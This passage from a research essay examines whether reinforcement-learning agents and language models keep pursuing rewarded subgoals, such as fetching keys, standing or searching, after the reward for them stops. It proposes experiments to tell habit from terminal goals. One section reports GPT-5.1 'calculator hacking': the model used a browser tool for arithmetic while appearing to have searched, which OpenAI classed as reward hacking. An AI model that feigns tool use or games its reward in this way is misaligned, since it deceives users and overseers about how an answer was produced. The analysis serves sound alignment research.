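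Without that calculation, the program estimates regret by subtracting the agent's recent reward from the highest it has ever earned in that maze. Suppose a maze has three chests, but the agent has always spent so long collecting keys that it has never opened more than one. Its highest and recent rewards are both 1, so the estimated regret is zero, although it could have opened two more chests. The program therefore won't favor this maze. In the keys-and-chests game, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than ordinary training.

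Regret can also mislead when the agent lacks information. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2024) calls one such problem regret stagnation. Suppose an agent at a fork cannot see which branch leads to the goal, and earns 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. Guessing earns 0 on average, so its regret is always 1. If its regret in ordinary mazes is at most 0.9, the program will keep choosing forks, where the agent has nothing left to learn. The paper's solution is to hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the levels with the highest regret and continue improving it in the others.

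Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested agents with the cheese in 122 positions in one maze and found some "blind spots" where even agents that had mostly learned the right goal failed. This is a milder form of the problem that Ngo and colleagues raised, in which an agent learns a goal with exceptions for the cases it met in training.

### What a reward for the key might add

These experiments did not reward the agents for collecting keys or shields, or for following the partner. They therefore show that an agent can pursue a means too far even when the means itself is not rewarded, but they don't show whether rewarding it makes this more likely.

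Rewarding the subgoal directly could, however, prevent varied training from working. A flat reward for each key can make hoarding keys the best policy, just as it made the detour the best policy in the open-door maze. Adding more mazes with spare keys would not change this. Variety helped in the experiments because the reward in the added mazes was correct.

*Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (Naderi, Akherati and Chen, 2026) studied an agent that did earn milestone rewards. The agent played Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft, and received 1 point the first time it reached each of 22 milestones in a game. These included making tools and mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe. The researchers added or removed a diamond and an iron pickaxe in saved game states. In 95.61% of cases, the critic gave the highest value to the state with both.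 Adding a diamond without the pickaxe did not have the same effect.

The critic had also learned that each milestone is rewarded only once. When the researchers swapped the agent's possessions from early in a game with those from later in it, the later possessions lowered the critic's estimate in both states in 89.1% of cases. A correct value function should do this, since an agent that already has a pickaxe can no longer get the reward for making one.

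The agent's behaviour does not suggest that it valued gathering things for its own sake, either. It ended 69% of games by walking into lava, which carried no penalty, whereas staying alive risked a penalty of 0.1 for each point of health lost. It stopped doing this when the researchers added a penalty of 2 for dying. An agent that valued gathering for its own sake would have had a reason to stay alive even without that penalty.

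But these games were like the ones the agent had trained on, in which it had often seen a diamond when it had no pickaxe. The CoinRun agent ran past the place its critic valued most, so the critic's estimates in Crafter may not show what the actor would pursue in an unfamiliar game. Naderi and colleagues also did not train a comparison agent without milestone rewards.

For a direct comparison, an experimenter would train two agents in the same keys-and-chests mazes and reward only one of them for picking up keys. The experimenter could then measure which agent gives up more chests for useless keys, and how many training mazes with spare keys each needs before it stops doing so. The key reward would have to be potential-based, so that the reward itself did not make hoarding keys the best policy.

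## Whether agents keep pursuing a milestone after its reward stops

A designer who has been rewarding an agent for fetching keys can stop in two ways. The designer can continue training with a reward for the treasure alone, as in the last stage of many curricula, or can end training, fix the agent's weights and release it into a setting without rewards. If training continues, the agent can unlearn the milestone, at least if fetching keys now lowers its reward. Fixed weights prevent this unlearning, so the agent will probably keep fetching keys, whether because it wants them, out of habit or because it expects a reward.

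### How fast further training removes a milestone

Once the reward for keys stops, further training only discourages fetching them when the detour lowers the agent's return. If a door is open but fetching the key takes no extra time, both choices give the same return, and the agent may keep fetching keys indefinitely.

Even where the detour does lower the return, unlearning can be slow, because an agent that nearly always fetches the key rarely tries the alternative. Suppose a simple agent with one adjustable preference at first fetches a useless key with probability p, and loses some return each time. Adding up the average policy-gradient updates gives the amount of training it needs before it fetches the key only half the time:

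(2θ + e^θ − e^(−θ)) ÷ (learning rate × loss), where θ = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

The first bracket is about 13 if the agent starts at 90%, 108 if it starts at 99% and 1,013 if it starts at 99.9%. A detour that lowers the return by 0.01 also takes 45 times as long to unlearn as one that lowers it by 0.45. An agent might therefore still be fetching useless keys when training ends simply because it fetched them very consistently before the reward stopped and the detour was short.

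### An agent with its own copy of the reward

Rong and Kleiman-Weiner (2024), in *Value Internalization*, removed a reward partway through training to study how children might keep their parents' values after leaving home. Their agent moved around a five-by-five grid with three obstacles and a green square. Each time it reached the green square, a simulated caregiver gave it a reward of 0.4 and it started again on a new grid. Each step forward carried a penalty of 0.045, but turning on the spot carried none. After 6,000 episodes of 20 steps each, the caregiver's rewards stopped and training continued.

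An ordinary agent soon stopped reaching the square, as expected from the rewards. Ignoring discounting, reaching a square four steps away earned a net 0.4 − 0.18 = 0.22 while the caregiver was there and −0.18 afterwards, so the agent then did better by staying where it was. If steps had carried no penalty, every policy would have earned zero after the caregiver left, and the agent would have had no incentive of this kind to stop.

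A second agent had an extra network that learned to predict the caregiver's reward from the state and the action. When the caregiver left, the agent received these predictions in place of the real reward. It kept reaching the green square as often as an agent whose caregiver stayed.

Nothing outside this agent rewarded it any longer, and it was still penalized for every step, so by the standard of the devaluation test it treated the square as an end. In one sense, though, the reward never stopped, because a copy replaced it. Habit is a weaker explanation of the result. In another experiment, Rong and Kleiman-Weiner trained agents with a single obstacle, then gave them 6,000 episodes with five obstacles and only the copied reward. These agents did better than agents whose weights had stayed fixed since the first stage, and about as well as agents that still received the real reward. They had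 learned from the copied reward to reach the square in harder surroundings, which a fixed routine could not have done. This is close to the new-routes test, although the agents found their new routes through further training rather than by working them out on the spot.

Reaching the green square was the whole task, however, and did not lead to anything else. In a further experiment, a boulder blocked another player's path to the green square, and the caregiver rewarded the agent when that player arrived. The agent learned to move the boulder out of the way as a step toward that outcome. After the caregiver left at 2,400 episodes, the agent with the copied reward continued to help in new grids, while the ordinary agent stopped. An experimenter could test whether the agent that kept helping had come to value moving boulders for its own sake by placing the boulder where it blocked nobody.

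The caregiver might more naturally have rewarded the agent for moving the boulder, since the agent's part was then over. Rong and Kleiman-Weiner expect that the agent would then learn that moving boulders is the goal, unless it could work out why the caregiver approved. This would be an example of the milestone view, but they predict it and do not demonstrate it. The agent's internal copy of the reward might even make matters worse than the original reward did. When they trained the copy on a twelfth of the data, the agent's internal reward rose while it reached the green square less often, because it had learned to go round in loops that the faulty copy rewarded and the caregiver never had.

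Ordinary reinforcement learning agents have no such copy. They have a value function, but its estimates fall to match if training continues after a reward stops. For language models, the nearest equivalent to the copy is the reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgments. If the judges approved of milestones and the developer keeps training the language model on that reward model, it still rewards milestones.

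### Robots that first learned to stand

Designers of game-playing agents often fade milestone rewards out instead of removing them at once. *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017) describes simulated robots, some humanoid and some four-legged, that competed in games such as sumo wrestling. Winning was worth 1,000 and losing −1,000. An untrained humanoid cannot even stay on its feet, so the researchers also rewarded basic skills such as standing and moving towards a target. At each step the reward was

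α × (reward for basic skills) + (1 − α) × (result of the match, once it is over)

and α fell steadily to zero over the first 500 rounds of training, or the first 1,000 in a penalty shoot-out. The robots typically spent only 10 to 15% of their training with any reward for basic skills.

For comparison, the researchers rewarded other robots for basic skills throughout training, as well as for winning. In sumo, these robots learned only to stand and move towards the centre of the ring. In the shoot-out, the goalkeeper learned to stand but not to defend, and the kicker carried the ball towards the goal instead of kicking it. Robots whose milestone rewards had faded beat them by a clear margin. These stronger robots charged at opponents or knocked them over with their heads, and one tried to trick a charging opponent by stepping aside at the edge of the ring.

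An early reward for standing did not stop the robots from learning to win. It is harder to judge whether they also came to value standing for its own sake, because some of the games still rewarded it. A wrestler that fell over lost, and a successful goalkeeper in the shoot-out still got a bonus of 500 if it was on its feet at the end. In a game where one humanoid had to get past another, the runner eventually learned to duck under the blocker's raised hand, which suggests that robots could give up an upright posture when it got in the way.

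The same researchers put a trained sumo robot in a simulated wind with no opponent, and it stayed upright. The robot was still meeting an early milestone long after the reward for it had stopped, in a setting it had never encountered. But it had nothing to gain by lying down, so a proper devaluation test would need a match that a robot could win only by dropping to the ground.

The same difficulty arises with curricula in strategy games. In *Emergent collective intelligence from massive-agent cooperation and competition* (2023), agents played Lux, a game won by the player with more city tiles. The first phase of training rewarded gains in workers, city tiles, research points and fuel. The second gave a reward only at the end of each match, and the third gave 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Workers and fuel still help an agent that cares only about winning, just as a pickaxe still helps a Minecraft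 player who wants diamonds, so continuing to gather them doesn't show that the agent values them for their own sake. A tester could check whether the agent still spends turns on research at the end of a match, when it can no longer affect the result.

### Language models that learned to search

A language model often has to learn to use a search engine before searching can improve its answers, so some developers reward searching itself at first. *R1-Searcher* (2025) describes a model trained in two stages. In the first, the researchers rewarded the model for searching and for following the required format, but not for answering correctly. In the second, they stopped rewarding searching and began rewarding correct answers.

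*R1-Searcher++* (2025) reports that its finished model made about 2.3 searches per question on average over four sets of questions, compared with 3.4 for another model, Search-R1. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Reinforcement Learning-based Agentic Search* (2025), Search-R1's reward depended only on whether its answer matched the correct one. The finished model therefore searched less than Search-R1, even though only the former had ever been rewarded for searching. The two models differ in other ways, so this does not show that the early reward reduced searching, but it gives no sign of a lasting attachment to searching. *Beyond Outcome Reward* (2025), which used a similar second stage, also reports that this stage moves the agent from exhaustive towards more accurate searching.

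*Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (Qin, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of rewarding tool use in a model that solved mathematics problems and could write and run code.

- Without a reward for using the tool, the model soon gave up writing code. Its early programs kept failing because of mistakes such as undefined variables, and it went back to reasoning in words.
- With a constant reward for each use, it called the tool more and more, until it ran out of space before giving a final answer. Its accuracy then fell.
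- With a reward that faded during training, it learned to use the tool without these ever-longer interactions.

Fading worked well for mathematics, but it may have had a lasting effect in another task. When Qin and colleagues trained models to answer questions with a search engine, the finished models made about 14 searches per question, roughly six times as many as R1-Searcher. The researchers had expected this because the training encouraged exploration early on.

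Many of those calls may have been worthwhile. The smaller of Qin and colleagues' two models scored higher than Search-R1 on four sets of questions that required combining several facts (46.9 against 37.0 on one set, for example). It scored lower on two of the three sets that required a single fact, although a faster and less exact retrieval system may partly explain this. If the model also makes 14 calls when one would be enough, it resembles an agent that fetches keys for open doors. But Qin and colleagues report only one average for each model, without separating the types of question, so the averages can't show whether it does this on single-fact questions.

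Even a high number of calls on easy questions could have several explanations. The model may search out of habit, or it may overestimate how much another search will help, like the agent that collected too many keys for its chests. The training method also replayed the model's earlier successful attempts, and Qin and colleagues found that imitating attempts with many tool calls could alone increase the number of calls. A wish for reward explains the calls less well, unless the model still expected them to be rewarded.

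A tester could include the answer in the question and count the model's searches. If it still searches, the tester could switch off the usual search engine and see whether the model tries to look up the answer in a way it has never used for this purpose. It would also help to train the same model without the early reward for searching, since some models may search too much even without that reward.

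A fall in tool use after the reward stops is also ambiguous. The model may have treated the tool as a means and dropped it when it stopped being useful, or training may have suppressed tool use that the model still needs. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) found that models trained on verifiable rewards can become worse at using tools and at reasoning at the same time. When incorrect attempts contain more tool-related text per turn than correct ones, the updates penalise tool use overall. Failed calls add to the problem because the model tends to try again, which makes the incorrect attempts longer.

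### A calculator presented as a search

When a developer releases a model with fixed weights, its rewards end, but this changes nothing the model can observe. If the model continues a rewarded behaviour, it is only doing what training disposed it to do. Its persistence is therefore weaker evidence of a terminal goal than persistence in an agent that is still training.

The clearest example from a widely used product is OpenAI's GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, which sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched the web. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) calls this "calculator hacking" and classes it as reward hacking, which implies that the behaviour had helped the model earn reward in training. Sheahan and Carroll's *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026) says that the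 model learned to invoke search superficially.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used another model to look for this behaviour in samples of real ChatGPT conversations. They found it in 11.0 of every 100,000 responses from GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 from GPT-5.4. It was more common in GPT-5.1, where it was the most frequent misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's comparison of these releases.

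The behaviour also appeared in conversations unlike those of GPT-5.1's own users. Sheahan and Carroll had newer models write a new final response for about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-5.1 showed calculator hacking about as often as it had after its release. Williams and colleagues used a similar method with recent conversations to forecast the rate for GPT-5.4, but they predicted only 1.7 cases per 100,000, about a twentieth of the true figure. They attribute most of the error to differences between their simulation software and the real product.

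If they are right, a change in the technical environment was enough to make the behaviour rare. That fits a response triggered by particular conditions better than a goal the model pursues wherever it can. The simulation may also just have given the model fewer chances to use the browser this way.

OpenAI's labels for the behaviour suggest different motives. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) lists what appears to be the same behaviour under the label "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which implies that the model pretended to search in order to avoid citations. The model might also have wanted to look as if it had searched, or might have acted as though a grader were still rewarding searches. This last explanation is plausible because changing another OpenAI model's beliefs about its grader changed that model's behaviour. Or the model may have had no purpose and repeated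 a sequence of actions that had worked in training.

The rates alone cannot separate these explanations, but fairly simple experiments might:

- A tester could give the model an ordinary calculator alongside the browser and tell it that the answer needs no citations. A model that only wanted the sum, or wanted to avoid citing sources, would have no further use for the browser.
- If the model still used the browser, the tester could stop the browser from doing arithmetic. A model that wanted to appear to have searched might run some other pointless query, while a model with a narrow habit probably would not.
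- The tester could train copies of the model on documents describing a grader that ignores searches. A reward-seeking model should then lose interest in pretending to search.

The changes between releases are also hard to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), GPT-5.2 showed some kind of deception in 1.6% of real traffic, significantly less than GPT-5.1. The rate of calculator hacking then tripled between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. An old tendency may have survived and grown stronger, or later training may have rewarded it again.

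### Goblins

A rewarded behaviour can also outlast its reward by entering the data that developers use to train the next model. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces one such habit, the models' use of goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the company released GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" appeared 175% more often in ChatGPT's responses, and "gremlin" 52% more often. The habit was even more noticeable in GPT-5.4, and OpenAI found that it was concentrated among users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. That personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", or about 78 times as many per response as elsewhere.

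The cause was a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style. When OpenAI compared responses to the same problems, this reward tended to score those with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher in 76.2% of the datasets it checked. Mentioning goblins was a by-product of the playfulness that OpenAI wanted to reward, and it is not a milestone because it does not lead to anything. But the case shows what can happen to a rewarded behaviour outside the setting where it earned the reward.

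OpenAI gave this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were in the prompt, but mentions of the creatures in responses without those instructions grew by nearly the same proportion during training. Training would have this effect if it strengthened a single tendency shared by both settings. When a behaviour is rare, adding a fixed amount to its log-odds multiplies its frequency by a roughly fixed factor. For example, adding 0.69 would raise the rate from 2% to about 4% with the Nerdy instructions, and from 0.02% to 0.04% without them.

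This pattern is evidence against reward-seeking. A model that mentioned goblins only to earn reward, and had learned when they earned it, should have left them out when the Nerdy instructions were absent. A simpler explanation is a habit that spread beyond its original context. The model might still have learned the wrong conditions for the reward, but it would be strange for that error to grow at the same rate as the habit.

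Developers also reuse some of a model's responses as training examples for later models to imitate, and this spread the habit to later models. OpenAI found many goblins and gremlins in the examples it had used to train GPT-5.5, as well as an unusual number of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI had withdrawn the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and GPT-5.5 never had it, but GPT-5.5 still mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even when OpenAI excluded GPT-5.4's Nerdy responses from the comparison. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creatures out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 had begun training before OpenAI found the cause. The old reward may therefore have affected GPT-5.5 directly as well as through the examples.

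As a stopgap, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, that forbids the model to mention goblins, several other named creatures or any other animals unless they are clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* gives the wording. A ban on goblins alone would have been more informative. If the model had then turned to creatures it had rarely mentioned before, that would suggest a more general goal, such as sounding playful. If nothing had replaced the goblins, a verbal habit would be the better explanation.

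The pursuit of a milestone could spread between agents in the same way. Suppose a designer rewards one agent for fetching keys, then trains a second agent to imitate recordings of the first, without ever rewarding it for keys. The second agent may fetch them too, and checking its own rewards would not reveal why. OpenAI could filter its data by searching for creature names, but the designer would have to work out, recording by recording, which trips to the key were unnecessary.
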